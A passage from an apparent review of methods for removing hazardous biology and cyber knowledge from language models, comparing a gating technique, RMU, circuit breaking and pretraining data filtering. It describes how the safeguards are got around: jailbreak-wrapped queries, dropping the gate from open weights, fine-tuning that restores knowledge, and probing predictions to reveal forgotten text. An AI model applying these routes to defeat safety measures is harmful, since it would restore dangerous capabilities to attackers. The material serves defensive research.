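$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{h-\alpha v}{\lVert h-\alpha v\rVert}$$

The formula changes the stream's direction but not its length. As with RMU, the later layers' keys stay the same, but those layers receive an input that no longer matches the subject.

On Zephyr 7B, the gate reduced accuracy on WMDP's cyber questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. RMU scored 28.20% and 57.50%, so the gate did slightly better on both. Zephyr's cyber accuracy had little room to fall, since it started only 18 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

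The gate protects only against questions it recognises. In a test with questions about invented authors, it caught 86% of those it should have caught, or 74% when the researchers wrapped them in known jailbreak prompts. It fired on 1% of unrelated inputs. The researchers didn't report how often it catches disguised cyber questions, which would be a harder test because harmful and harmless requests in that field can share most of their vocabulary.

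The gate can reveal which text the model was made to forget. On the invented authors, it made the model predict forgotten text worse than unseen text. An attacker who knows this can look for unusually bad predictions, and this attack separated forgotten from unseen text with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

Such a gate offers almost no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can run the model without it, with no relearning needed. Turani and colleagues say that removing the gate restores the original model, and they recommend using one only for models whose weights stay private.

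### Leaving the material out of pretraining

A model that never learned a fact has no key to reactivate or value to find. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary data and some on data without hazardous biology.

Their filter uses a list of technical terms that another language model extracted from 24,453 biology papers. It flags any document containing at least two of these terms. The strong version removes every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. The weaker version uses a trained classifier to recheck flagged documents from the final training phase, and it kept nearly half of them. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

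The filtered models did no better than guessing when they had to rate each answer without seeing the other options. On multiple-choice questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than models treated with circuit breaking, one of the baselines in the tests of CIR. Multiple choice is a poor measure here, because picking the longest option scores 46% on the full set of biology questions.

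Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same fine-tuning didn't change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also resisted about 10,000 steps of training on the hazardous papers themselves, more than ten times as long as the unlearning methods lasted.

This seems to contradict Rosati and colleagues, who brought a filtered model above 60% in 126 steps. Learning rates don't explain the difference, since O'Brien's team used 0.00002 and Rosati's team used rates above and below that. However, O'Brien's team left out questions that a model can answer from the options alone, while Rosati's team reports the standard benchmark. Rosati's filtered model also finished well above 50%, the unfiltered version's score when O'Brien's team stopped training it. A model can't recover more than it would have known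 without the filter, so the attack must have taught it new material or shortcuts for the test. Filtering can prevent recovery, but an attacker who has the hazardous material can still teach it to the model.

Filtering the training data also does not prevent a model from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about published abstracts and supplied the relevant abstract with each. The filtered models answered well, but models with circuit breaking did not, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever it comes from. The researchers recommend using both methods, although none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. They add that a user who can search for such passages could also read them without the model's help, so the extra danger may be limited.

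O'Brien and colleagues' experiments cover only biology. Cyber knowledge looks harder to filter because a model can learn much of the skill an attacker needs from ordinary code, and no developer of a general-purpose model would remove all code. By August 2025, several leading developers had said that they filter harmful material from pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.
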